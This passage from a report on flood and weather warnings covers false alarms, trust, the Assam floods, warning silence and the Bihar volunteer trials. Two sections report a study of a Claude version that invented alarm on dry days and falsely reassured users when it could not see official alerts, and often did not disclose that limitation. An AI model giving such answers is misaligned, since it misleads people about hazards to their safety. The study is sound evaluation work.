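Farmers answered 61% of calls after a correct forecast, but the rate was 9.2 percentage points lower after a false alarm. Because some farmers answer more often than others, a better estimate compares each farmer's answering rate after a false alarm with their own rate at other times. By that measure, the rate fell by 4.5 points. It fell both among farmers who were told the probability and among those who heard only an expected amount, so stating the probability did not prevent the effect.

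A telephone survey of about 500 users suggests that the farmers also used the forecasts less after a false alarm. Among those whose last forecast had been correct, 54% said they had relied on the service for a farming decision in the past month. The share was about 14 points lower among those whose last forecast had been a false alarm. Their stated trust in the service was only three points lower, well within the margin of error, but it fell more clearly under a different definition of a false alarm.

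The games the farmers played earlier for small sums help explain the reaction. After a round in which the forecast failed, farmers picked the better of two villages about 84% of the time, down from the usual 87%, and staked less on their choice. Losing confidence was a mistake in the game, because the weather followed the stated odds exactly and a failed forecast was no evidence about the quality of the next one. It is more reasonable with the real service, where a wrong forecast is some evidence, though weak, that the service is poor.

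Farmers with more to lose reacted more strongly. The fall was 5.3 points larger among those who grew the more weather-sensitive Arabica coffee, 3 points larger among those who disliked risk, and 1.6 points larger among those without working irrigation. The fall was 6.2 points in areas where rainfall varies widely from year to year, compared with 11.1 elsewhere. Farmers who are used to unpredictable rainfall may be more forgiving of a forecaster.

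### Why the first forecasts matter most

Surendra and colleagues describe this learning with a simple model. Trust is a number between 0 and 1, and each forecast moves it towards 1 if the forecast is right or towards 0 if it is wrong:

new trust = (1 − *g*) × old trust + *g* × result

Here the result is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, and *g* is the weight a farmer gives to the latest experience, which shrinks as experience grows. In the researchers' simulation, *g* is 0.2 divided by the forecast's place in the sequence, so it is 0.2 for the first forecast and 0.02 for the tenth. A second formula uses trust to calculate the chance that the farmer answers the phone.

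With those settings, a wrong forecast lowers trust and the chance of answering much more if it comes early. A farmer who starts with trust of 0.5 has a 50% chance of answering. If the first forecast is wrong, trust falls to 0.4 and the chance of answering to 27%. If trust has instead reached 0.6 by the tenth forecast, the farmer has a 73% chance of answering. A wrong tenth forecast then lowers trust to 0.588 and the chance of answering to 71%.

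The calls fitted this pattern. When a farmer's first five forecasts had all been right, the drop after a later false alarm was 4.6 points, or about a third, smaller. These farmers also reported higher trust months later.

A new service could start with one-day or two-day forecasts, which are more often right, and add longer-range forecasts once people know the service. This idea is an inference from the farmers' behaviour, and nobody tested it in a trial in Karnataka. It also has a drawback, because a family with two days' notice can save less than one with seven.

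Farmers who don't answer these calls miss only a rain forecast, and another comes five days later. Flood warnings are rare, and a family may have much stronger reasons to listen to one. But if the warning comes by recorded call, a family that doesn't answer won't hear it at all.

### When fewer warnings would do more good

Even if false alarms reduce compliance, warning less often makes sense only if the added compliance with the remaining warnings prevents more loss than the abandoned warnings would have. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out when this happens by adding compliance to the cost-loss rule, under which a household should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents (C/L).

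Suppose that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, six villagers run up the hill for an hour at $10 each, which costs $60. If a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to 90% of his warnings could be false alarms even if his judgement is perfect.

Now let *q* be the chance that people act on a warning, and *p* the probability of the event. A warning has an average cost of

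*q* × C + (1 − *q*) × *p* × L

because people either pay for the precaution or run the risk. If *q* is the same for every threshold, the best threshold is still C/L. Low compliance is therefore no reason by itself to warn less often. The threshold should rise only if warning less often makes people comply more.

Roulston and Smith assume that it does, and write

*q* = *t*^λ

where *t* is the warning threshold and λ measures how badly people tolerate false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always complies. If λ is 1, only 10% comply with warnings issued at a 10% threshold, and 60% comply at a 60% threshold. The table shows what this means for the fable if λ is 1 and every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common.

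| Warning threshold | Share who comply | Share of the average loss that warnings save, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, if everyone complied | 100% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 59% (the best choice) | 59% | 34% |

With people this intolerant of false alarms, the boy should wait until he is nearly 60% sure before raising the alarm. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks much too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule, but it could make sense if false alarms make people less likely to comply.

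That result rests on the unrealistic assumption that all probabilities are equally common, which would mean the event happens half the time. When the researchers made high probabilities rare, as they are for severe weather, the benefit of raising the threshold mostly shrank. At a C/L of 1%, the best threshold could cut average costs by more than half, but only if the event was fairly common and people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. For rare events and very intolerant people, the saving was under 5%, because these people act only on near-certain warnings and forecasters are rarely near certain.

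Floods that harm a village are rare, so the second case probably fits Bihar better. Roulston and Smith also assumed a relationship between threshold and compliance, and acknowledged that the true relationship was poorly understood. The road-salting experiment tested the idea directly, but raising the threshold from 20% to 30% produced no significant gain.

In the earlier comparison of seven-day and two-day warnings, the household beside the embankment gained 60,000 taka by obeying all of the early ones and 20,000 by obeying all of the late ones. If it obeyed every late warning, false alarms would have to make it ignore more than two-thirds of the early ones before the late ones were better. One false alarm in Karnataka reduced phone answering by 4.5 points, far less than two-thirds. Dozens in a row might do more damage, though, and moving buffaloes takes more effort than answering a phone.

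### An American attempt to reduce false alarms

After a series of deadly tornadoes in 2011, the US National Weather Service worked harder to reduce false alarms. Its investigators had found that frequent sirens had desensitised many residents of Joplin, Missouri, before a tornado killed 158 people there. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false alarm ratio fell only from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015. Over the same period, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of fell from 75% to 58%.

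Those percentages make it hard to see how much the service gave up. Suppose for simplicity that each warning covers at most one tornado. For every 100 tornadoes, the 2011 figures mean 75 hits and about 203 false alarms, and the 2015 figures mean 58 hits and about 135 false alarms. The service avoided 68 false alarms but left 17 more tornadoes without a warning, so one in five of the warnings it stopped issuing would have been right.

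For this to help, people would have to respond much better to the remaining warnings. If half of them took shelter when warned in 2011, about 65% would have had to do so in 2015 for people to shelter from the same number of tornadoes. Even the strongest estimate by Trainor and colleagues implies that a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise the share who take shelter from 50% to only about 54%. The true loss was probably smaller than this calculation suggests, since an emergency manager in Minnesota told the newspaper that not all the missed storms were a cause for concern. But a small reduction in the false alarm ratio can clearly lead to many missed events.

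### Missed events and forecasts that keep changing

Missed events also lower trust. In Karnataka, the share of calls that farmers answered was 3.4 points lower after a forecast of no rain was followed by rain, and 4.5 points lower after a false alarm. The estimate for missed events is less certain because there were far fewer of them. According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found lower trust in the National Weather Service, and weaker intentions to respond to future tornadoes, after either error in American tornado warnings.

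If the two errors do similar damage to trust, the choice between them should depend on the direct harm each causes, and missed events usually cause more. A false alarm costs the household beside the embankment 1,000 taka, while a missed flood costs it animals and grain worth 8,000 taka. In the road-salting game, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% saved $30,000 on 30 rounds of salt, but left nine more freezing nights without a warning, which cost $45,000.

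People may also judge a missed event by whether they expected a warning. A village that has never received warnings may not blame anyone for a flood, but once an office has promised alerts, a flood without one is the office's failure. Families who took the lack of an alert to mean they were safe may also have done less to watch the water themselves, a danger that the next section covers.

Forecasts that keep changing look like errors even when they are sound. If forecasts are calibrated and make full use of the latest information, today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Monday's 30% chance of a flood might rise to 60% on Tuesday in four cases out of ten and fall to 10% in the other six, since 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. The probability has to reach 100% or 0% once it is clear whether the flood has happened, and it would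 stay at 30% all week only if no useful new information arrived.

Changes in a forecast are a bad sign only if they are predictable. If an office's seven-day forecasts nearly always fall as the date approaches, the early ones were too high. The office can check for this by comparing its old forecasts for the same day at different lead times, without waiting for complaints.

A yes-or-no warning can also change when the forecast barely has. Suppose the warning threshold is 25% and the probability on four successive days is 24%, 27%, 23% and 28%. The office would stay silent, warn, cancel and warn again. It could avoid this by issuing the warning at 25% and withdrawing it only when the probability drops below a lower threshold, for example 15%. A few warnings would then last longer than necessary, but a family that has already moved its animals loses little by waiting another day. If the message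 included the probability, people could also see that 27% is almost the same as 24%.

However, an office should not hide real changes to look consistent. If the chance rises from 30% to 60% overnight and the office holds back the new figure, families who would act on it lose a day. Cyclone Akvan made landfall about 375 kilometres from where a private forecaster had placed it three days earlier, which shows how much a sound warning may need to change. Officials can prepare people for changes by including in each message the time of the next update and the reason for any change.

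### What to do after a false alarm

An office may be able to limit the damage from a false alarm in advance by including the probability in the original warning. This remedy has the best experimental support, though the evidence is mixed. It helped the students who salted roads, but farmers in Karnataka who heard probabilities still answered less. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared five ways of showing a tornado's likelihood with the plain outlined area that the US weather service uses, and found that people understood the versions with likelihoods better.

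Explaining a false alarm afterwards might also help, since many people in the tornado interviews thought false alarms happened for no good reason. But the evidence that explanations change behaviour is weak. In one of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, telling participants how the computer produced its advice, and that following it would benefit them in the long run, made no meaningful difference to their decisions. On average, participants abandoned the advice after three nights.

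In the Karnataka trial, explanatory calls slightly reduced the drop in answered calls associated with wrong forecasts, but they also made farmers less likely to answer in the first place. Among farmers who received only forecasts, each ten-point rise in the share of wrong forecasts was associated with a drop of about 9.9 points in answered calls, compared with 9.2 points among those who also received explanatory calls. But among farmers whose forecasts had all been right, the extra calls lowered answering by 7.7 points. On those estimates, the explanatory calls reduced answering overall, whatever the share of wrong forecasts.

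The office can explain a false alarm in the all-clear, which it has to send anyway. After a false alarm in the invented village of Rampur, the message could read: "The river stayed 40 centimetres below danger level and is now falling. The chance of a flood was 3 in 10, so we warned you. We will warn you again if the chance is that high." This takes about 15 seconds to read aloud. It gives the reason for the warning, makes clear that the forecast allowed for no flood, and prepares people for the next warning. The office should also mention any further rain it expects, so that families don't return too soon. Nobody appears to have tested such a message in a flood-prone village, but an office could easily do so by sending it to half of the villages after the next false alarm.

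Volunteers could also keep a public tally at the panchayat office, listing each warning, its stated chance of flooding and whether a flood followed. People could then check whether about three in ten of the "3 in 10" warnings came true. An honest count might lower trust if people think the warnings are far more accurate than they are, as Americans did with tornado warnings. The tally should therefore include the floods that the warnings caught and how much notice families had, as well as the false alarms.

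Money may matter more than explanations for keeping trust after a false alarm. A family that borrowed to hire a boat has a legitimate grievance even if it understands probability, because it still has to repay the loan. Anticipatory cash moves that cost to a donor and seems likely to protect trust too, but the cash trials described earlier measured food, debt and mood, not whether people obeyed the next warning. Future trials could measure that at very little extra cost.

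AI assistants that answer weather questions could add false alarms of their own. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, gave a version of Anthropic's Claude the official alert data for 32 American cases in which no alert was in force. It raised some level of alarm in 87.5% of the cases when given neutral instructions, but in none when given the instructions from a working product, which told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. Anyone who connects such an assistant to flood alerts should therefore test it on ordinary dry days as well as days with a warning.

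## Relying on a forecast too much, too little, or on its silence

Appropriate reliance is a better aim for a warning office than more trust. People rely on a forecast when they let it, or its absence, settle what they do, and their reliance is appropriate when it matches how good the forecast is for that place and hazard. A family that stops listening to a poor warning service has made a sensible choice, because losing trust does harm only when the warnings were trustworthy.

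Suppose a phone app sends two kinds of alert to the invented village of Rampur. Floods follow 40% of its river alerts but only 8% of its flash-flood alerts. For a household beside the embankment, moving costs 1,000 taka and saves 8,000 if a flood comes, so the household should move only for alerts that come true more than 12.5% of the time. Moving for 100 river alerts costs 100,000 taka and saves 320,000, a net gain of 220,000. Moving for 100 flash-flood alerts costs the same but saves only 64,000, a net loss of 36,000. The household would take that loss if a campaign persuaded it to trust every alert, and would miss the gain from river alerts if the flash-flood false alarms made it delete the app.

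A high response rate therefore does not prove that a service is good. *Google bolsters its A.I.-enabled flood alerts for India and Bangladesh* (Kahn, 2020) describes preliminary research in India by Google and Yale University. The research found that about 65% of people who received a flood warning took some protective step, and that a warning doubled the chance that they would. Whether 65% is too high or too low depends on how many of the warnings came true and what each household had to give up to act.

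In 1997, residents of Grand Forks relied too much on a forecast, planning for the stated river level as if the water could not go higher. Official Indian forecasts can also be far off. At 8 p.m. on 28 July 2026, the Central Water Commission (CWC) forecast that the Baitarani river at Anandpur in Odisha would rise 1.78 metres in five hours, to a record level. It rose 27 centimetres, according to SANDRP (2026), an Indian environmental network that monitors rivers and dams. A family that relied on that forecast would have left home in the dark. But a family that stopped trusting the CWC would also have been wrong, because the river passed its record at Bhadrak the next day and stayed above it for about 76 hours.

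South Africa had the opposite problem in January 2026. Its weather service issued a red level 10 warning, its highest, and *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) describes the forecast as accurate. But the evacuation of Kruger National Park began only after the flooding started, and hundreds of guests needed emergency rescue. The paper relies on preliminary reports, so it can't show whether managers doubted the warning or believed it but had no plan.

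### The Assam floods of July 2026

On the evening of 19 July 2026, Rojo Neog left his house in Upper Assam, in north-eastern India, to buy candles after rain cut off the electricity. The Dikhow river rose suddenly and swept him away. "There was no warning, nothing," his niece said (ABC News, *After deadly floods in India, experts call for better warnings*, 2026). More than 100 people died in Assam's floods that year, which state officials called the worst in about six decades.

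The India Meteorological Department had forecast heavy rain. Its *All India Weather Summary and Forecast Bulletin* (2026) of 18 July covered the next day in Assam, where the water would arrive, and in Nagaland, the hill state upstream. The table compares the department's forecasts with what happened.

| Time | Forecast or event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 1:39 p.m. | For 19 July, forecasters expect "very heavy" rain at isolated places in Assam and Meghalaya, but only "heavy" rain in Nagaland and three neighbouring states |
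| 19 July, 6:30 a.m. | A landslide in Mon, Nagaland, kills at least eight people |
| 19 July, 8:30 a.m. | The gauge at Tuli in Nagaland has collected 200 mm in 24 hours |
| 19 July, 10 a.m. | Water covers the only road out of Nepalikhuti, a village in Assam |
| 19 July, about 1:30 p.m. | Nepalikhuti is under roughly 2.7 metres of water |
| 19 July, 1:43 p.m. | Forecasters raise Nagaland and its neighbours to "very heavy" for that day |
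| 20 July, 9 p.m. | The Dikhow peaks at Sivasagar town, about 0.3 metres above its record |

The India Meteorological Department raised its forecast for the hills about a quarter of an hour after a village in the plains had flooded. Climate Fact Checks' *The Flood That Was Forecast* argues that the forecast worked and the alerts went out on time, citing red and orange alerts across Nagaland on the evening of 18 July. Those alerts may well have been good, but they covered Nagaland, and most of the people who later drowned lived in a neighbouring state.

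Even a perfect rain forecast would have been a weak flood warning. World Weather Attribution's *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (2026) estimates that three-day and thirty-day rainfall this heavy occurs in the region more often than once every two years. The state government stressed how unusual the day was, with rain in Nagaland's Mokokchung district 493% above normal, according to The Sentinel's *Sivasagar, Charaideo Floods Linked to Nagaland Rains and Landslides* (2026). Both findings can be true because a normal day's rain is an average that includes dry days, so a wet monsoon day can easily bring several times as much. Averaging rainfall over a region and three days also lowers the figure for a local downpour.

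Residents had also heard such forecasts many times. In June the department warned of heavy to very heavy rain across the north-east for a week (Nagaland Tribune's *IMD warns of heavy to very heavy rainfall across Northeast* (2026)). On 14 July, with heavy rain again in the forecast, floods were affecting some 9,500 people in six districts, including Sivasagar, and nobody had died (News On AIR's *Floods continue to affect six Assam districts* (2026)). The 18 July bulletin forecast heavy rain or worse that day in 18 regions of India. A family in Sivasagar that didn't treat this bulletin as a reason to leave home was relying on it about as much as it deserved.

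The family needed a forecast for the Dikhow. There appears to be no public record of what the CWC or Google's systems forecast for that river on 18 and 19 July, so outsiders cannot tell whether they missed the flood or produced a forecast that never got beyond a website. Google does forecast the Brahmaputra at Neamatighat, near the city of Jorhat, and labels the gauge there "higher-confidence". But the Brahmaputra drains about 320,000 square kilometres there, so a flood on a small tributary hardly shows at the gauge.

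Google's flash-flood model may not have been a better tool here. It estimates the risk in each square from the forecast weather and local conditions there, and Zlydenko and Cohen mention no input for rain that falls in the hills and runs down into the square. Much of this water arrived that way. The model's population limit would not have excluded Sivasagar district, which had about 430 people per square kilometre at the 2011 census.

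Official messages understated or misdescribed the flood even after it had begun. Free Press Journal's *Army Joins Rescue Efforts As Floods Worsen Across Assam; IAF On Standby* reported that Sivasagar and six other districts were under "low to moderate" flood alerts as soldiers joined the rescue. On 24 July the state's disaster authority told people to keep away from the Dikhow because it was continuously rising, although the CWC's readings showed it falling (IANS's *Assam flood* (2026)). The advice was right because the river was still 1.86 metres above its danger level, but anyone on the bank could see that it was not rising.

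*Cloudburst Claim* (Assam Times, 2026) reports that its writer did have a warning, a call on 19 July from a doctor in Mon who had watched the rain and feared floods downstream. The writer usually passes such reports on, but did not fully believe this one and thought, "who would believe me?" Under the cost-loss rule the doubt mattered little, because forwarding a message takes almost no effort and is worth doing even at a small chance of a flood, provided the sender makes clear that it is one person's report and where it came from.

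Other families were reassured by past floods. Neog's niece said that the family saw a little water in the morning and expected it to go down. *When the distance from the river meant nothing* (Bhardwaz, 2026) describes a household reportedly 20 to 25 kilometres from the Dikhow that had lived through floods before, received no alert, and ended up in chest-high water. Officials also relied on the past, telling a central government team that Sivasagar and Charaideo districts "were never flood-prone", though the Dikhow had set new records at Sivasagar in 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2024.

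### What no alert means

Few of these families seem to have been used to getting alerts, so their experience can't show what happens once people are. When alerts become usual, a day without one carries a message as well, and people may take it to mean that they are safe. How far they should depends on how many floods the service catches. Let *b* be the chance of a flood before anyone knows whether there is an alert, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. Then

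P(flood | no alert) = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

In the invented village from the first section, *b* is 2%, *r* is 60% and *f* is 1.8%, so the chance of a flood on a day without an alert is 0.8%. The table repeats the calculation for a day of very heavy rain, when *b* might be 20%, and for two weaker services. One has a recall of 22%, the same as the US weather service's flash-flood warnings had for severe floods in Google's test. The other doesn't cover the village.

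| Service | Chance of a flood without an alert, ordinary day | Chance of a flood without an alert, very heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 60% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Recall of 22% | 1.6% | 17% |
| No coverage | 2% | 20% |

On the ordinary day, silence is harmless in all three cases. In very heavy rain, the household beside the embankment should stay put if its service has a recall of 60%, because the 9% chance of a flood without an alert is below the household's threshold of 12.5%. With either of the other services, it should move its animals even without an alert. The household needs to know which kind of service it has to choose correctly.

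Google's flash-flood model leaves out places with fewer than 100 people per square kilometre. This limit reflects how many news reports are available, not how dangerous the floods are, so people in a thinly populated valley can't infer anything about their risk from the absence of an alert. A phone that reliably gives river flood alerts may give none for flash floods, which cause about 85% of all flood deaths according to an estimate cited by Zlydenko and Cohen.

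A warning service's benefit can be cancelled if people take its silence as reassurance and stop watching the river. Suppose a family that watches the river notices half of all floods in time. A service with a recall of 60% would raise that to 80% if the family kept watching, assuming the family and the service catch floods independently. If the family stopped watching, it would be warned of only 60%. With a recall of 22%, it would be warned of only 22%, less than half of what it noticed alone. Nobody appears to have measured whether flood alerts make villagers less watchful, but researchers could ask about this in any survey of people who receive them.

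Silence can also come from a fault. SANDRP describes a gauge at Gavachi in Gujarat that was 0.6 metres below its record at 3 p.m. on 31 July 2026, after which the public chart shows no more readings. Three days earlier, when the river at Telkoi in Odisha broke its record, the CWC placed the gauge in the wrong state and issued its alerts for Gumla district in Jharkhand. Until it corrected the mistake about four hours later, people near Telkoi who were waiting for a CWC alert received none, and people in Gumla had a false alarm. Among those who receive warnings, Bhardwaz describes households with no electricity, poor internet and nowhere to charge a phone except shops with their own power supply.

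An office can reduce the danger by announcing at the start of the season which floods it can and can't warn about. For Rampur, a volunteer could read out: "We warn when the river gauge is likely to pass danger level. We can't warn of a broken embankment or sudden water from the hills. If the water is rising, don't wait for us." During very heavy rain, the office could also send a message when the chance of flooding is below its warning threshold, such as "We have checked the river at Rampur. The chance of a flood by Thursday night is about 1 in 20." That would let people tell a low risk from a broken system. But farmers in Karnataka answered fewer calls when they received more of them, so the office should send these messages only on days when people are already worried.

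### Chatbots that cannot see the alerts

People who receive no warning may ask an AI assistant whether they are safe. Fadurudeen built an assistant for severe weather. When he tested it in Tucson, Arizona, a version without access to official alerts told him there were none, although the US National Weather Service had two in force. He then recorded real alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed 69 of them to a version of Anthropic's Claude under different conditions. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

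| What the model received | False reassurance |
|---|---|
| Neutral instructions, no alerts | 26 of 69 (37.7%) |
| The same, plus an instruction to disclose that it can't see live alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) |
| Neutral instructions and the alerts | 0 of 69 |
| The working product's instructions and the alerts | 0 of 66 (three requests failed) |

The answers described calm conditions or no immediate threat. None denied outright that an alert existed, which would have been easier for a worried person to check. Many of the remaining answers given without the alerts were also poor. Under neutral instructions, 19 prepared the user for a different hazard, 7 played down the real one, and only 17 of the 69 dealt with it properly.

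The instruction to disclose was meant to be a simple safeguard, but it failed. The rate of false reassurance went from 37.7% to 44.9%, a difference that could easily be chance but shows no sign of improvement. Only 12 of the 69 answers disclosed that the model couldn't see alerts, and another 31 offered reassurance without disclosing this. An earlier trial of the instruction found no false reassurance in 16 cases, which shows that small tests can be misleading.

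The study has serious limits. It covers one model and American alerts, and Fadurudeen, who built the product, was the only person to rate the answers. He wrote the final rating scheme after a first pass in which he had counted false reassurance in 9.1% of the product's answers, and under the new scheme the figure was zero. He discloses this and plans to release the answers so others can check them. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so short flash-flood and tornado warnings are probably missing, and no alert was in the most extreme category. He also didn't rate whether the advice was sound. The main finding is still easy to believe, because a stronger model might word its answers more carefully but couldn't know about an alert that nobody gave it.

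Anyone who connects an assistant to flood alerts in India would need to distinguish whether an alert is in force, the assistant checked and found none, or it couldn't check. Fadurudeen's product does this for places outside the United States by reporting that it has no coverage there instead of giving the model an empty list, which would look as if there were no alerts. Such a product also needs to filter out drills. Ten of his original cases were tsunami warnings that were actually test broadcasts, and his product would have passed them on as real.

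### Whom people listen to

There is little evidence on which messenger people in flood plains prefer. In the accounts from Assam, people heard from neighbours first. Prakash Sharma, a dairy farmer in Nepalikhuti, had just finished milking when people began talking about the river, and he used a ladder to get his elderly parents onto the roof. Each messenger has different information, and each can fall silent for reasons unrelated to the risk. The table lists plausible reasons, several of which occurred in 2026.

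| Messenger | What they can add | Why they may be silent in a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | Speed, and the forecast change in river level | No coverage, no signal or a flat battery |
| Volunteer | Local landmarks, and answers to questions | The alert didn't arrive, or the hamlet is cut off |
| Village head | Access to a school building or boats | Waiting for instructions from the district |
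| Official agency | Gauges, forecasters and the power to order people out | It named the wrong district, or a whole state |
| Friend or relative upstream | Sight of the rain or the water before it arrives | Fear that nobody will believe them |

A family does best with at least two messengers who don't depend on each other. A volunteer who repeats Google's alert can help explain it, but a cousin upstream who can see the water adds new evidence that a flood is coming. Google's river forecasts in India use the CWC's gauge readings, so a faulty gauge can cause errors in both Google's and the CWC's forecasts, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

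### One official voice

Many governments hold that only the national weather service should issue public warnings, and the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, agrees. This is because people who hear two different warnings may wait to see which is right, or choose the one that lets them stay at home. Before Cyclone Akvan, Odisha was already evacuating when a private company forecast landfall in the neighbouring state, which gave families on Odisha's coast an excuse to stay.

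The case against the principle of relying on a single source is that the source can be wrong, late or absent, leaving people with no other warning. The official mistakes at Anandpur and Telkoi happened within a day of each other, and a second forecast might have exposed the first error within hours. A rule that barred all private forecasts would also have barred Google's river alerts, which reach places where official warnings often don't.

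A workable compromise is to allow many forecasts but only one evacuation order. Suppose the CWC's model gives a 10% chance of a flood at Rampur and Google's gives 40%. A family can't know which to believe, and averaging them to 25% is only a guess. Forecasters can do better by weighting each model by its past performance on that river, as the monsoon forecasters did with their blend. The agency could then issue one message with one probability, and mention the disagreement only if it changes the advice. Google already directs Flood Hub users to official sources, but that helps only if the official source has a forecast for the same river and people can find it.

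Such conflicts will probably become more common because running a forecast service has become cheap. Ndlovu's WhatsApp service for South Africa, which uses an open AI weather model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, costs $1,430 to $1,730 a month. He compares that with more than $1 million for a weather radar. The comparison overstates the value of his service, because a radar observes where rain is falling now, while the model forecasts broad weather patterns on a grid of about 25 kilometres. The service is also poorly suited to the floods he describes, since by his own account the official forecast was good and the response was late.

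A private service can also stop or change. Ndlovu's depends on American government weather data, NVIDIA's software, rented computers and WhatsApp, and a new price or policy at any of them could end it. Google is far more stable, but it can replace its model or change its undisclosed threshold for phone alerts at any time. A higher threshold would mean fewer alerts, and villagers would probably conclude that the river had become safer. If the service ended, they would see the same lack of alerts as in a dry season.

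A government that lets a company's alerts become part of its warning system could ask the company to promise not to make major changes during the flood season without notice, and to send a final message if it closes the service. It could also ask the company to give the national agency a copy of its past forecasts, so that the agency can judge any replacement. The government has a duty to provide river data, because the company's forecasts need it. SANDRP noticed in 2026 that hourly readings were missing from the CWC's public charts for several gauges.

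### How far forecasters rely on AI

If one official source is to weigh AI forecasts for everybody else, its forecasters must rely on them neither too much nor too little. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. One American forecaster saw about 40 of 50 AI runs take Hurricane Melissa to category 5 and still held back from forecasting a category 5 storm, so forecasters don't always copy the model. But one case can't show whether they generally rely on it too much or too little.

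The best-documented example is an AI system that the US National Weather Service trained to translate its hurricane bulletins into Spanish, described in *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025). In the pilot in San Juan, Puerto Rico, forecasters had one hour to review and edit each translation before the system sent it out automatically. If a forecaster was too busy to look, the translation went out unchecked. That default is defensible in a hurricane, when a late translation may be worse than an imperfect one, but the forecaster's silence gives false reassurance because the public can't tell a checked bulletin from an unchecked one.

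Translating a public cyclone advisory took forecasters 45 minutes to an hour before the system, and five to seven minutes in 2023. The system's score, which measures how closely its text matches the version humans finally approve, rose from an estimated 65% before training to 99%. The score goes up if the translations improve, but also if tired reviewers accept more of what they are given. Human translations aren't a perfect standard either. Quality checks on about 44,000 sentences of past translations removed over 9,000 inconsistencies, many from small human errors.

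Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues also plan full automation for offices without bilingual staff, where nobody on duty could spot a mistake. A weather service could test how closely its reviewers read by planting a few errors in practice bulletins, such as a wrong river or a missing "not", and counting how many they catch. The same test would work for flood forecasters, using an AI forecast that contradicts the upstream gauge.

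## Measuring what warnings do for the people who receive them

River forecasts can be accurate all season without helping anyone. For a warning to protect a family, someone in the household has to receive it in time, understand it, believe it and act on it, and the action has to leave the family better off than it would otherwise have been. Precision, recall and the Brier score evaluate the forecast but measure none of these five steps.

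Suppose water enters 100 homes in a village after a correct flood warning. Seventy households receive the warning before the water arrives, 50 of them understand it, 40 of those believe it, 25 of those move their animals, and 20 of those save more than the move cost them. If the warning office had reached 90 households instead of 70, and the proportions at each later step had stayed the same, about 26 households would have benefited instead of 20. If the office knows only that its forecast was correct and that many people lost animals, it can't tell which step to improve.

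The steps don't always come in this order. A family may follow its neighbours to the embankment without having heard the warning, or leave while thinking the forecast is probably wrong. An evaluator therefore has to ask about each step separately.

Deployers mostly publish figures about the messages themselves. Google counts notifications sent, India's agriculture ministry counts farmers texted, and the Indian Red Cross counts alerts delivered and confirmed as accurate. Figures on what happens after delivery often lack a comparison group. According to Agri Times, the Indian government found that 31% to 52% of farmers adjusted their planting after the 2025 monsoon forecasts. But farmers adjust their sowing every year as the rains arrive, and the survey can't show how many would have done so without a forecast.

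A randomised trial can answer that question. Researchers choose by lottery which places get the programme, so the places with and without it are alike on average, and a later difference between them is due to the programme or to chance.

### The volunteers in Bihar

Jagnani and Pande's trial in Bihar is the main randomised test of AI flood warnings. They began with a 2019 pilot in six districts, where the heads of randomly chosen panchayats received Google's flood alerts by WhatsApp and text message. One aim of the pilot was to find out whether local government could spread the alerts (Jagnani and Pande).

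The main trial started in 2021 in 12 districts and compares the 160 panchayats that have paid volunteers with the 159 that don't. Phone alerts go to both groups, so the difference between them measures what volunteers add to those alerts, not the value of the forecast.

That distinction matters less where almost nobody has a smartphone, because the comparison group then gets almost no warning. It matters more as phones spread, because a volunteer network that looked excellent in 2022 might add little in a village where every household already gets the alert by phone.

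IDinsight, the research company that surveyed households after the 2023 floods, gives results for two seasons.

| Households with volunteers, compared with those without | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts received per household | 2.40 (up 294%) | 3.52 (up 503%) |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive an alert before the water | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to say they trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

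The increases imply that households without volunteers received about 0.8 alerts each in 2022 and 0.7 in 2023, while those with volunteers received about 3.2 and 4.2. This is strong evidence that volunteers get alerts to households. Two other summaries of the 2022 season report nearly identical increases in the chance of receiving any alert, 27% and 28%.

More seriously, none of the summaries gives the share of comparison households that had each outcome described as "more likely". If half of them received an alert, "28% more likely" could mean that 64% of households with volunteers received one, or 78% if the writer meant percentage points. That 14-point gap is larger than the whole effect of many programmes.

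The evidence is thinner on the next steps. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than those without. The summary gives no result for households near the river, and the trial's public registration names no subgroups, so the inland result may be a chance finding from looking at several subgroups. An effect inland is still plausible, because people there can't watch the river rise.

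The best-known result is a 30% cut in medical costs, which the Innovation Commission, citing a 2024 paper by Jagnani and Pande, credits to flood forecasts two to four days ahead. IDinsight reports that households with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness, a fall of 35.51%, and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, a fall of 8.92%. Both percentages imply the same starting figure, about 19,400 rupees, so they are most likely shares of one total, probably all medical spending by comparison households. If so, the combined fall was about 44%, and 8.92% is not the percentage by which injury costs fell.

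Both groups had the forecast, so whichever percentage is right, the difference is due to the volunteers. It is unclear whether they helped by warning people early. According to J-PAL, Yuganter, the charity that runs the network, also trains volunteers in community outreach during floods. A volunteer who goes door to door after the water comes could prevent illness by telling people which wells are safe. A third group, whose volunteers did outreach but passed on no alerts, would have separated the effect of outreach from the effect of the alerts.

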